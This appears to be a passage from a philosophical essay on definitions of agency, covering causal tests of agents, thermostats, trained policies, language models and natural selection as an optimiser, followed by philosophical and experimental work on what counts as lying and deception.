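*Agents and Devices* classifies a system by asking whether a goal or a mechanical rule gives the better short description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues' first objection is that this cannot work when a system has very few possible behaviours, because every behaviour then has a short description.

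A small calculation supports them. Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and can go left or right. It can follow only four fixed rules: always left, always right, towards the cheese, or away from it. If an observer gives each rule a weight of ¼, the device account of a mouse that always runs to the cheese will be at least a quarter as good as the best possible agent account, so the odds that the mouse is an agent can never exceed 4 to 1, even after a thousand rounds.

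So the objection succeeds, but it shows only that the formula is inconclusive in such cases, not that it gives a wrong answer. The problem is also partly that the example is so small. If the observer watched the mouse on many kinds of ice, with the cheese in many places, there would be far more possible rules, and "it wants the cheese" would be a much shorter summary than most of them. But an observer who arranges this variety is already doing something close to what Kenton and colleagues recommend.

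Their second objection is that a definition based only on what a system actually does may count the rock in the pipe as an agent. Whether the formula makes this mistake depends on what counts as the rock's behaviour. If the rock just lies there, no description is shorter than the device description, and the goal adds nothing. The goal helps only if the rock's size counts as something the rock chose. With 1,000 possible sizes, a device description has to specify the right one, while "it wants to stop the water" identifies it. The agent account could then be favoured by up to 1,000 to 1, before a penalty for the length of the goal. Hardly anyone would count a rock's size as behaviour, so the rock is a weak counterexample to this formula.

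The example's general point is still sound. Two systems can behave identically in every situation so far and still differ in what they would do in others, and the formula has to treat them alike. This is a serious defect if the formula is meant to define agency, but it matters much less if the formula only measures how confident an observer should be that something is an agent. Anyone who found a perfectly fitting stone in a pipe would reasonably suspect that somebody had put it there, though they would occasionally be wrong. *Agents and Devices* is closer to the second use, since it presents its answer as a measure of how much sense it makes, subjectively, to call something an agent.

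### Thermostats, trained policies and their makers

People pass the test easily, since they usually change what they do when told that their actions will have different effects. Thermostats are less straightforward. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. When the room is too cold, the thermostat switches the heater on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. It does not adapt, so by itself it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat to switch the heater on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent.

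They treat reinforcement learning the same way. In this method, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and its developers then usually freeze the learned policy.

| System | Does it adapt when its actions have different effects? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Usually, if informed | Agent |
| Rock in the pipe | No | Not an agent |
| Thermostat | No | Not an agent |
| Thermostat with its creation process | Yes, because the designers would have built it differently | Agent |
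| Frozen reinforcement-learning policy | Generally not | Generally not an agent |
| Reinforcement-learning training process | Yes, because it would have produced a different policy | Agent |

"Discovering Agents" concedes that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but argues that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process. A frozen policy that plays chess well makes good moves because training strengthened whatever led to wins, and this is a real difference between the policy and the rock.

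*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) quotes a different view, that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own perception and learning. By that standard, the designers' foresight counts against the thermostat's autonomy.

The creation process can also suggest the wrong goal. Retraining a policy in altered environments reveals what the training rewards, but a trained system may not adopt the reward as its own goal (Ward, 2025, *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*). A policy trained in mazes where the cheese is always in the right-hand corner might learn to find cheese or to find right-hand corners. Both habits earn the same reward during training, so the training process is the same agent with the same goal in either case. Predicting what the policy will do in a new maze requires knowing which habit it learned,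 and the only way to find out is to test the policy itself.

### A plug carved to fit

An invented case, not from Kenton and colleagues, helps show what the creation process contributes. A plumber measures a pipe and carves a stone plug to fit it. The plug turns out to be physically identical to the rock that blocked the other pipe by accident, and it stops the water equally well.

Neither stone would change if its pipe were wider, so neither is an agent by itself. The plug together with its creation process is an agent, because the plumber would have carved a larger plug for a wider pipe. The rock together with its creation process is not, because the river would have produced the same rock whatever the width of any pipe.

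This distinction is sensible because it explains why each stone fits, which we could not learn by examining the stones. But the plumber does all the adapting and was already an agent, so including the plug in the system adds nothing. We would not normally say that a carpenter and a chair together make up an agent, except in the trivial sense that the carpenter is one.

Under this definition, a thermostat has the same status as a plug. Neither is an agent alone, but each is part of one when we include its maker. Yet people hesitate over the thermostat and not the plug. The creation process can't explain why the thermostat is a borderline case, because then every spoon and doorstop would be one too. A better explanation is that the plug doesn't respond to anything, whereas the thermostat itself responds to the temperature in a way that usually keeps the room comfortable.

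Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar artefact, a thermometer made from a blueprint. If a model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, their procedure labels the blueprint as the decision and accuracy as the goal. If the model omits the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer as a decision aimed at accuracy. They find this reasonable, because somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer. But someone who reads only the smaller model could easily conclude that the thermometer is trying to be accurate. Similarly, a model of the plug that omitted the plumber would give the plug the goal of stopping the water.

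The definition implies that a thermostat alone is not an agent, so anyone who is sure that it is one can object. A defender can appeal to the creation process, including the designers in the system when answering this critic and leaving them out when answering a critic who thinks thermostats are not agents. This is legitimate as long as the defender says which system each verdict is about. But a verdict about the thermostat and its designers does not answer the first critic, whose objection is about the thermostat alone.

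Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, blurred this line when he commented under Kenton and colleagues' Alignment Forum post that the thermostat "inherits its agency" from its designers. If the thermostat inherits agency, the plug does too. In the same comment, he suggested fixing this with a narrower class of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and do not merely inherit agency from the evolution, design or training that made them. A person would qualify, but the thermostat and the plug would not. He called these thoughts half-developed.

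### What counts as a policy?

Everitt was replying to Ryan Carey, who had raised a more basic problem. The definition works well once someone has sorted the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, but a physical system does not come with its variables already sorted. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents.

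Everitt answered that repetition provides a natural way to sort the variables, and pointed to an appendix about a program that repeatedly chooses a slot machine and receives a payout. In this example, the policy is whatever stays fixed within a round and can change between rounds. The program's policy in the second round depends on its choice and payout in the first. Summarising the first round and keeping only its influence on the later policy gives an arrow from the payout mechanism to the policy.

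This helps when a system faces the same situation many times, but someone still has to decide how long a round lasts. In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post, Roman Leventov pointed out that people and other reflective agents can change their whole policy in response to a single event. For them, there may be no clear division between what happens within a round and what changes between rounds. He also thought most readers would find it strange to call a system together with its creation process an agent, since people generally think of agents as physical objects. He suggested a less loaded word, such as "consequentialist".

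Two of the six authors later made a similar criticism of their own definition. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) notes that the earlier paper never says what makes a variable a mechanism. One can describe the mouse on the ice with or without mechanism variables, and the two descriptions are essentially the same causal model, but the procedure finds an agent only in the first. The 2024 paper also objects that the procedure gives only a yes or no, and that it is theoretical and can't readily be applied in practice.

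Their replacement is the measure of goal-directedness that compares predictions based on a supposed goal with random guessing. In a simplified version of the example, without ice, a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is perfectly predictable from the location of the cheese.

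This measure needs no mechanism variables, but it is based on what the system actually does, so the accidental rock is a problem again. If the rock can only lie still, it scores 0. If its size counts as a choice among 1,000 options and only one of them blocks the pipe, it gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem, which is that a goal may predict behaviour well in one setting and badly in another. They suggest that interventions like those in the earlier definition might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work. The 2024 measure therefore avoids the 2022 definition's dependence on how somebody sorts the variables, but unlike that definition, it can count a lucky outcome as goal-directed.

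### Later versions and language models

Between these two papers, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues restated the causal account in a 2023 blog post, treating agency as a matter of degree. They kept adaptation as the most important feature but measured it by its speed, its effectiveness and the range of changes it can handle. They also added other dimensions, such as how many options a system has and how consistently it pursues a long-term goal. They ranked a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. Giving the thermostat a low rank is more natural than saying that it is not an agent by itself but is an agent when considered together with its designers.

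Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adapted the definition into three conditions. A system must act towards an objective using information from its environment, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adjust its behaviour to keep up its performance when that relation changes. They describe agency as a spectrum, but exclude the thermostat, because it cannot adapt, and objects that achieve outcomes entirely by accident. They credit language models with "contextual" adaptation, meaning that a model adjusts its responses to the conversation so far while its parameters stay the same.

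The 2022 verdict on frozen policies seems to imply otherwise. Suppose a user tells a language model that, on this computer, the command that normally copies a file will delete it. A competent model will stop using that command to make copies. The warning changes how the model handles requests in this conversation, but not the rule that takes it from any text to the next words, because the warning is only more text. Whether the model's policy has changed depends on which of these we call its policy, and that is one of the choices of frame that Abel and colleagues describe.

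*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* distinguishes reactive agents, which respond differently to different observations, from adaptive agents, which respond differently to the same observation after learning. The model responds differently to the same request to copy a file, which looks like adaptation. But someone could argue that the observation is the whole conversation, including the warning, and is therefore new.

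A good reason to reject that reply is that it would also exclude people, the clearest example of agents. A person can be described as following a single fixed rule that maps everything that has ever happened to her to what she does next, and under that description she never changes her policy. The definition therefore has to count at least some changes that come from a system's experience, even if a deeper rule stays the same. A simple thermostat still doesn't qualify, because no series of temperatures will make it reverse its rule when the heater starts to cool the room. A more sophisticated controller would qualify if it detected that the room was getting colder and tried the opposite setting.

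*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines agents similarly. It requires an agent to have a "policy generator", which determines what to do based on the agent's goals, observations, memory and capabilities. This excludes a program that manages other software by a fixed policy, but includes a system that keeps context across conversations, chooses its own steps towards a user's objectives and adjusts its approach in response to feedback.

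Adapting once, after a clear warning, is still weak evidence of a goal. Ward notes that language models may change their behaviour for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of a prompt, and would be more inclined to ascribe agency to a system that adapts robustly, in many environments, to achieve coherent goals. This complicates the experiment that Kenton and colleagues have in mind, because the experimenter has to change the prompt to tell a model that its actions will have different effects, and the model may be responding to the new wording rather than its meaning. The experimenter would need to word the same warning in several ways, and also make similar changes in wording that leave the effects of the model's actions unchanged. Only a model that changed its behaviour in response to the warnings, and not the other changes in wording, would be adapting as the definition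 requires.

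## Evolution by natural selection: goals without an agent

Kenton and colleagues count a training process as an agent because it would have produced a different policy if the program's actions had led to different outcomes. Natural selection similarly shaped animals by trial and error and would have shaped them differently in a different environment. Yet most people would deny that natural selection is an agent, so it is a harder test of the definition than the rock in the pipe, which does not adapt to anything.

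### Design without foresight

Selection depends on a correlation between an animal's genes and the number of offspring it leaves. If rattlesnakes with slightly better rattles survive more often, perhaps because predators are wary of the noise, the genes for better rattles become more common in the next generation. Nobody has to compare the rattles or choose one. In *An Alien God* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, emphasised how much this process rules out. For example, rattles cannot have evolved for the benefit of the people they warn, because helping people does not by itself give a snake more offspring.

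He used the human retina to show that selection cannot plan. The nerves run in front of the light-sensitive cells and pass back through the retina to reach the brain, which causes a blind spot. An engineer would turn the cells round and reroute the nerves at the same time. No single mutation does both, and an animal with only half the change would be blind. Its genes would die out, however good the finished eye might have been.

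Suffering does not affect selection unless it affects reproduction. Old elephants, for example, starve after they lose their last set of teeth. A gene for a quick death would not change how many calves they have, since they will have no more, so it would not spread.

Still, the results are far from random. Yudkowsky thought that theologians who inferred a designer from living things were nearer the truth than people who believed that mice arose spontaneously from straw and dirty shirts. Mutations occur at random, but those that help an organism reproduce are more likely to spread, and over millions of years this small bias can produce an eye.

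### Is the agent selection or the organism?

The best reason for treating selection as an agent is that it sometimes helps us predict what will happen. A doctor who relies on one antibiotic can expect the bacteria to "find" a way round it, without knowing which mutation will provide one. Dennett disqualified the lectern because treating it as an agent doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already.

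In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha defends treating organisms as agents but warns against treating natural selection as one. Wilson illustrates the distinction with a cactus in a review of the book. A biologist who says that the cactus grows spines to protect itself is treating a product of selection as an agent. Someone who says that nature chose the spines is treating the process as an agent, which Okasha thinks often leads to confusion.

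An organism qualifies as an agent because it has what Okasha calls unity of purpose. Its traits evolved because they contribute to a single goal, the organism's own fitness, which is roughly its success in surviving and reproducing. This unity can break down, as when mitochondrial genes make some flowering plants male-sterile. The genes benefit because they are passed on through seeds and not pollen, but male sterility is not a goal of the plant.

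Okasha argues that theory does not support the general claim that selection has the goal of maximising fitness, because the models in which selection maximises fitness depend on restrictive assumptions.

An invented wood shows how selection can reduce fitness. Every tree is either short or tall and competes for light with one random neighbour. Two short neighbours leave 3 seedlings each. Two tall neighbours leave only 1 each, because they shade one another and have spent their energy on their trunks. When a tall tree stands beside a short one, the tall tree leaves 4 seedlings and the short one leaves none. If a fraction s of the trees are short, the average numbers of seedlings are:

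short trees: 3s

tall trees: 4s + (1 − s) = 1 + 3s

all trees: s(3s) + (1 − s)(1 + 3s) = 1 + 2s.

Tall trees always produce one more seedling than short trees, so they take over. As they do, the average number of seedlings per tree across the wood falls from 3 to 1.

Each tall tree resembles a sensible agent, since it would do worse if it were short. Selection does not resemble an agent that wants the trees to leave many seedlings. We could say instead that its goal is to spread whichever type is leaving more seedlings, but that only restates how selection works, just as saying that the lectern wants to stay put only restated its behaviour.

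Wilson objects that unity of purpose is rarely all or nothing. People have conflicting motives and are still agents, so a plant could be one despite some conflict among its genes. Evolution involves conflict too. Foxes evolve to catch rabbits while rabbits evolve to escape foxes, and Yudkowsky concluded that no single Evolution directs both, and that there are as many "evolutions" as there are reproducing populations. A single evolving population might still be an agent.

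Even if a population did have the goal of reproducing, its members need not share it. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* uses taste as an example. A liking for sugar and fat led our ancestors to scarce calories, and it still leads us to ice cream now that calories are plentiful. We are like the policy that was rewarded for finding cheese but learned to look for right-hand corners.

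### Optimisation without agency

In 2020, Alex Flint proposed a definition of optimisation that does not mention agents or minds. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by starting with a guess, x, and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone changes the guess from 1.4 to 1 while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that.

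| System | Optimising system? | Flint's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program finding the square root of 2 | Yes | It recovers when someone changes its current guess |
| Builders with materials, food and a plan | Yes | They replace walls that someone removes overnight |
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | It rolls back after a push, but a barrier can stop it |
| The same ball with a robot that wants it at the bottom | Yes, more strongly | The robot can lift the ball over the barrier |
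| Tree | Yes | It grows back even from a stump |
| Moving billiard balls | No | Shifting one ball changes where they all stop |
| Satellite | No | After a push, it stays in its new orbit |
| Bottle of water with its cap on | No | Water that gets out does not return |
| The universe | No, or extremely weakly | It tends towards disorder, but nearly all possible configurations are disordered, so the target is not small |

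Flint counts a tree as an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent. He also denies that natural selection drives a tree's growth. Selection may explain where the seed came from, but it is not present in the patch of ground where a felled tree sprouts again.

Flint refers in passing to life on Earth as an optimising system, and his definition also seems to cover the invented wood. If the wood contains even a few tall trees, it will move towards being all tall, and planting more short ones only delays this. The wood ends up with a third as many seedlings, but it is still an optimising system because his definition doesn't require the target to be good for anything. It is less clear whether real populations qualify, because the target moves whenever the climate changes or another species evolves.

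The capped bottle comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. He worried that someone might train a program without realising that it had learned to optimise things itself, and he wanted a definition that one could check against the program's source code. He argued against the idea that a system optimises something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or did something random. By that definition, a bottle cap optimises the amount of water in the bottle, because it keeps in far more than no cap would, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose.

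Filan conceded that this example does not refute every definition of the same type. Describing the cap as a rigid object is simpler than describing it as an optimiser, so a definition that compares descriptions, as *Agents and Devices* does, can exclude it. He therefore added the example of his liver, which is too complicated to exclude in this way. He could not earn any money without his liver, but it is not optimising his bank balance. Flint responds that we should ask only whether the whole system optimises, because asking which part is the optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

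Filan wanted a definition based on how a system works inside. He was confident that gradient ascent, a standard method of improving a solution in small steps, is an optimisation process, because he could see that each step improves its objective a bit. He called evolution only "sort of an optimisation process". If the objective is the number of seedlings, selection in the wood makes things worse at every step. Filan later wrote in a review of his own post that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed the definition he was asking for.

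Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimiser" for two different things. A selection process tries many options, evaluates each one, and keeps the best. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for instance, has to steer by what its sensors detect during its only flight. Demski also classes thermostats and plants as control processes. A chess program combines the two, because it plays one game but considers many options before each move.

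Demski calls evolution "obviously a selection process", but he notes that it doesn't quite fit. In an ordinary search, only the final answer matters, and failures along the way waste only time. Evolution has no final answer, and every option it tries is a living animal. Earlier results also restrict later ones, as they did with the retina. Selection also lacks the foresight of a chess program, which tests moves in a model of the game and so can reject bad ones without playing them. Without such a model, selection eliminates a bad design only after real animals have had it and failed to reproduce.

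### Goal-directed but not an agent

Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about which processes have goals. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) revisits a debate between the biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Nagel held that a goal-directed system can reach its goal from many starting points and stays on course despite disturbances. He added a condition to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Both men assumed they already knew, apart from a few problem cases, which processes were goal-directed, and they tested their theories against the clear cases. Okasha doubts that this assumption was justified, partly because "goal-directed" is not a technical term in biology.

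The marble supports his doubt. Flint accepts a very similar case, the ball in the valley. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea likewise regard a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, because gravity guides it to the bottom. Nobody in this dispute thinks the rock is an agent, so it is a clear negative case for definitions of agency but a borderline case for definitions of goal-directedness.

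Babcock and McShea argue that goal-directed behaviour needs guidance from a field, meaning something larger that surrounds the thing it guides. A dung beetle uses polarised light from the sky to walk in a straight line away from a dung pile, and it gets lost if experimenters block its view. An agent has some of its guiding fields inside itself. A rip current that carries a swimmer out to sea guides her from outside, but if she swims out to get away from noisy children, her own wish for quiet directs her muscles. A rock controls no part of itself, so it has almost no agency.

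On the Aldabra atoll, birds called rails have repeatedly evolved to be flightless. Babcock and McShea count the lineage as goal-directed because the island's ecology steers it towards flightlessness, but they don't count it as an agent because the ecology is outside the lineage. Okasha holds that nobody who accepts Darwin's theory can think of evolution itself as having a goal. The two views are closer than they sound, since he is mainly rejecting the idea that evolution follows a plan, and a lineage can change in a predictable direction without one.

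Their theory gives the expected result for the rails, but it does worse elsewhere. In the invented wood, the selection for height comes from the other trees, which are inside the population. By the same reasoning, the wood partly directs itself and should have some agency. Babcock and McShea do attribute some agency to hurricanes, because a hurricane's rotation shapes its eye. They also hold that a beetle has more agency when it cannot see the sky, because less of its guidance is external, and they regard this as a virtue of the theory. But without a view of the sky, the beetle is worse at steering towards its goal, so they seem to be measuring something closer to independence than to agency.

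Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), require three things of an agent:

- Individuality: the system must maintain its own boundary, as a cell does by producing its membrane. A gas has no boundary except its container.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system must at least sometimes change how it interacts with its surroundings. A diver and someone who falls off a cliff drop in the same way, but the diver brought the drop about by jumping.
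- Normativity: the system must regulate its interactions by a standard of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity.

The last row of this table is an inference from their definition, and the other rows are their own verdicts.

| System | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
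| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evolving population | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | No |

A population comes closer to meeting the individuality condition than one might expect. The full condition requires a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation, and animals depend on one another as parents and mates. It is doubtful that a population meets the asymmetry condition, because its members do the acting. For example, beavers change the conditions in which beavers evolve by flooding valleys, but individual beavers build the dams.

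A population clearly fails the normativity condition. A bacterium swims towards the food it needs to survive, but selection has no comparable tendency to keep a population going. Suppose two tall trees growing side by side in the wood left only 0.9 seedlings each. Tall trees would still take over, and the wood would then shrink by a tenth every generation until it died out.

Barandiaran and colleagues drew their conditions from the ordinary use of words like "action", so the conditions predictably fit ordinary examples. Evolution is a slightly more independent test because it was not among the systems in their table. A drawback of the conditions is that they also exclude a thermostat, because people chose the temperature it maintains.

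### Does counterfactual adaptation make evolution an agent?

If an experimenter had permanently introduced predators to Aldabra before the rails lost the ability to fly, birds that could fly would have left more chicks, and the population would probably have kept that ability. If we treat the population's mix of traits as its policy and each generation as a round, the policy changes when its effects change. The policy would stop responding to such changes if flying made no difference to the number of chicks. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would therefore seem to identify the mix of traits as a decision and reproduction as its goal.

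This is an inference from their definition, and it depends on treating inheritance as the way a population learns between rounds. But Everitt treated the payouts of a slot machine in much the same way. If a population is not an agent, it would also be hard to explain why a training process is one, since neither needs foresight.

Evolution cannot be excluded just because selection often fails to find the best available policy, which the theorem assumes agents always choose. People often choose badly too, and we still call them agents. Everitt's narrower class of "proper agents" also fails to exclude evolution. It leaves out the thermostat because the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers, but natural selection had no designer and no earlier training, so evolution would be a proper agent.

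Antibiotic resistance shows that a process without a mind can get around obstacles in a variety of ways, so the intuition that evolution is not an agent is partly mistaken if it rests on assuming otherwise. But the intuition also reflects a real difference. Anyone who took selection for an agent would expect it to repair the retina and keep trees short, and it does neither. Yudkowsky observed that amateur biologists make many wrong predictions of this kind because they think like designers. The intuition therefore counts against the definition, which is too broad if it is meant to capture what people mean by an agent. Counting evolution as an agent is a less serious error than counting a rock as one, since people are less sure about evolution and a population really does adapt.

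Requiring foresight would exclude evolution, but it would also exclude the bacterium and AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves without looking ahead. Requiring normativity would keep the bacterium but probably exclude training processes, whose developers choose what to reward. It would be simpler to keep the test and replace the word "agent". "Goal-directed", Babcock and McShea's word for the rails, suits evolution better than Leventov's suggestion, "consequentialist", which Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* uses for a reasoner that works out the consequences of its actions. Evolution cannot do that. Populations and training processes would then count as goal-directed because they adjust to the effects of what they do, without any implication that either is an agent.

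## Lies and honest mistakes

Definitions of agency mostly depend on how a system responds to the effects of its actions. Definitions of lying also depend on what a speaker believes, and speakers can be wrong about the facts. A speaker may believe or disbelieve a statement, and the statement may be true or false, so there are four cases:

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
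| **The speaker believes it** | Honest truth | Honest mistake |
| **The speaker disbelieves it** | Would-be lie that turns out true | Ordinary lie |

The best-known would-be lie comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War. Fascist guards ask a condemned prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is. Ibbieta believes Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards that Gris is hiding in the cemetery. By chance, Gris is there. The guards arrest him and let Ibbieta go.

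Adult English speakers agree that an ordinary lie is a lie and an honest truth is not, and nearly all of them deny that an honest mistake is a lie. They disagree about the fourth case, Ibbieta.

### The standard definition

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Mahon gives the traditional definition of lying. To lie is to make a statement that one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. This contains four conditions:

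- Statement: the liar uses language or some other conventional sign. A nod or a message in Morse code can be a lie, but wearing a wedding ring when one is unmarried cannot.
- Disbelief: the liar believes that the statement is false.
- Addressee: the liar is speaking to the person who is meant to believe it. If two people know that the FBI is tapping their phone and discuss a fictitious pick-up at midnight, they are not lying to the FBI.
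- Intention to deceive: the liar wants the addressee to believe the statement. Actors and people telling jokes usually do not.

An honest mistake meets three of these conditions. Someone who misreads a timetable and tells a friend the wrong time is making a statement to the friend and wants the friend to believe it. It is not a lie only because the speaker believes it too. The definition does not require the statement to be false, so it implies that Ibbieta lied.

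Deceiving differs from lying. Mahon's traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A lie deceives nobody if nobody believes it. Deceiving also doesn't require a statement or an addressee, so one can deceive people by wearing a wedding ring, or deceive the FBI over a tapped phone. Ibbieta lied, by the traditional definition of lying, but he did not deceive the guards about where Gris was, though he may have deceived them about what he believed.

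A few philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, hold that people can deceive by accident. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. On this view Steffi has deceived him, although what she said was true and nobody in this dispute thinks she lied.

Computer scientists have translated the conditions for lying into logic. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, compared several of these attempts with the philosophers' conditions. The first to meet all of them was a formula by Chiaki Sakama and colleagues, in which speaker i lies to listener j about p:

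C_ij p ∧ B_i ¬p ∧ I_i B_j p.

The three parts mean that i communicates p to j, that i believes p is false, and that i intends j to believe p. An estate agent who sincerely but wrongly tells a customer that a flat has been renovated has not lied, because the agent believes the statement and so the second part is false.

Heidenreich faulted another formula, by Barry O'Neill, because it implies only that the speaker wants the listener to think the speaker believes p. But some philosophers prefer that version because of cases like one Mahon describes. A crime boss secretly suspects that a henchman is an informer and tells him, "There are no informants in my organization." The boss wants the henchman to think that the boss believes this, but does not expect the henchman to believe it. The traditional definition implies that the boss is not lying, which seems wrong to many people. Heidenreich therefore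 faulted O'Neill's formula for departing from the traditional definition where that definition may be mistaken.

### Bald-faced lies and misleading truths

A bald-faced lie is one that the speaker does not expect anyone to believe. Krstić (2021) describes a gambler who tells his wife that he was not gambling when she has just caught him with that afternoon's betting tickets. In a case by the philosopher Thomas Carson, a student who cheated in an exam tells the dean that he did not. The dean already knows the truth, but punishes only students who confess. If the gambler and the student are lying, then lying does not require an intention to deceive, and the traditional definition is too narrow.

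Some defenders of the definition reply that the student does intend to deceive. Others could argue that he is not lying. Negotiators who say "That is the highest I can go" often know that nobody will take them literally, and the student's denial might be a similar formality.

Carson replaced the intention to deceive with the condition that the liar guarantees the truth of the statement. This explains why jokes and lines in a play are not lies, since nobody guarantees that they are true. But Mahon points out that it is hard to see how the student can offer the dean a guarantee when both of them know that the statement is false. If the student cannot, Carson's definition also implies that he is not lying, although Carson designed it partly to count his statement as a lie.

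Andreas Stokke suggested that a liar proposes that speaker and listener both accept the statement for the purposes of the conversation. The student seems to propose this. But people can accept a statement in this way while only pretending that it is true. Two guests at a party may talk about "the man drinking a martini" when both know that his glass contains something else, and neither is lying to the other.

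Philosophers have not reached general agreement on a replacement for the traditional definition, and they still disagree about whether the student lies. His case is therefore too uncertain to refute that definition by itself. It is also irrelevant to definitions of deception, because the dean doesn't end up with a false belief.

Misleading truths raise the opposite problem. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers, "Valentino's been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks." This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Mary believes what she said, so under the traditional definition she did not lie. If John concludes that she has not seen Valentino, she has deceived him.

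In the table of four cases, Mary's answer counts as an honest truth, which is plainly the wrong label. The table sorts statements only by whether the speaker believes them and whether they are true, so it leaves out what else the speaker is trying to make the listener believe. Mary's case is therefore a reason to keep intention in a definition of deception, even if bald-faced lies are a reason to remove it from a definition of lying.

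Ordinary speakers use the word "lie" more broadly than the traditional definition allows. *Are the Concepts of Truth and Lying Shared Across Cultures?* reports an experiment in which 3,660 people from ten countries, including Chile, China, Germany and South Africa, judged statements that were literally true but implied something false. They classified some of these statements as lies, and the pattern of answers was very similar across countries. A defender of the disbelief condition could accommodate this result by applying the condition to what the speaker implies as well as to the literal words. Mary would then be lying, because she disbelieves what she implies.

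### Must a lie be false?

Philosophers had mostly relied on their own intuitions about would-be lies until Turri and Turri (2015) tested other people's intuitions in *The Truth about Lying*. In their stories, federal agents want to detain Jacob's friend Mary, who has exposed government corruption. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house, but she is at the grocery store.

In the first experiment, 170 people in the United States each read one of two versions. In one, Jacob tells the agents that Mary is at her brother's house, which is an honest mistake. In the other, he tries to mislead them by saying that she is at the grocery store, but accidentally tells the truth. The researchers asked half the participants whether Jacob lied and the other half whether he told the truth, and they counted the answer "he did not tell the truth" as an accusation of lying. By this measure, 78 per cent accused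 him after the would-be lie and 8 per cent after the honest mistake.

This seems to support the traditional definition, but Turri and Turri suspected that the question had skewed the answers. Participants might have answered from the point of view of Jacob, who thinks he is lying, or been reluctant to answer "no" because that would sound like excusing him. In a second experiment, Turri and Turri therefore asked 167 new participants to choose among four descriptions that separated what Jacob tried to do from what he did. Each participant read a story about one of the four cases.

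| Case | Most popular description | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest truth | He tried to tell the truth and succeeded | 95% |
| Honest mistake | He tried to tell the truth but failed | 88% |
| Ordinary lie | He tried to tell a lie and succeeded | 95% |
| Would-be lie that turned out true | He tried to tell a lie but failed | 88% |

In a third experiment, 80 participants chose between "actually did lie" and "only thinks he lied". When Jacob's dishonest statement was false, 90 per cent chose "actually did lie", but when it was true, only 10 per cent did. Turri and Turri concluded that a lie has to be false.

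Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann (2016), in *Lying despite telling the truth*, argued that the new options created a different problem. If lying requires only disbelief, someone who tries to lie will almost always succeed, so "tried to lie but failed" sounds strange. Participants may have taken it to mean that Jacob failed to say something false, which is true of him. The researchers repeated the second and third experiments, adding to each option the missing fact that Jacob's statement turned out to be true. Participants now chose between saying that he lied although it turned out to be true and that he did not lie because it turned out to be true. In the two experiments, 72 and 81 per cent said that he lied.

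They also tested the "tried but failed" format on a case with an obvious answer. Jacob makes a promise and tries to keep it but cannot. Most participants chose "He tried to make a promise but failed to make a promise", although he clearly made one. This is good evidence that people use such options to report that something went wrong in the story, even if the words literally mean something else.

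The dispute continued with a story about Karen, who denies that her children swam in a neighbour's pool. She thinks they did, but they did not. Turri and Turri found in 2021 that 74 per cent of participants preferred "Karen thinks she lied but did not actually lie" to "Karen thinks she lied and did actually lie". In a later experiment, 266 people chose the first description and then had to classify their own answer. More than half, 154, classified it as "Karen did lie".

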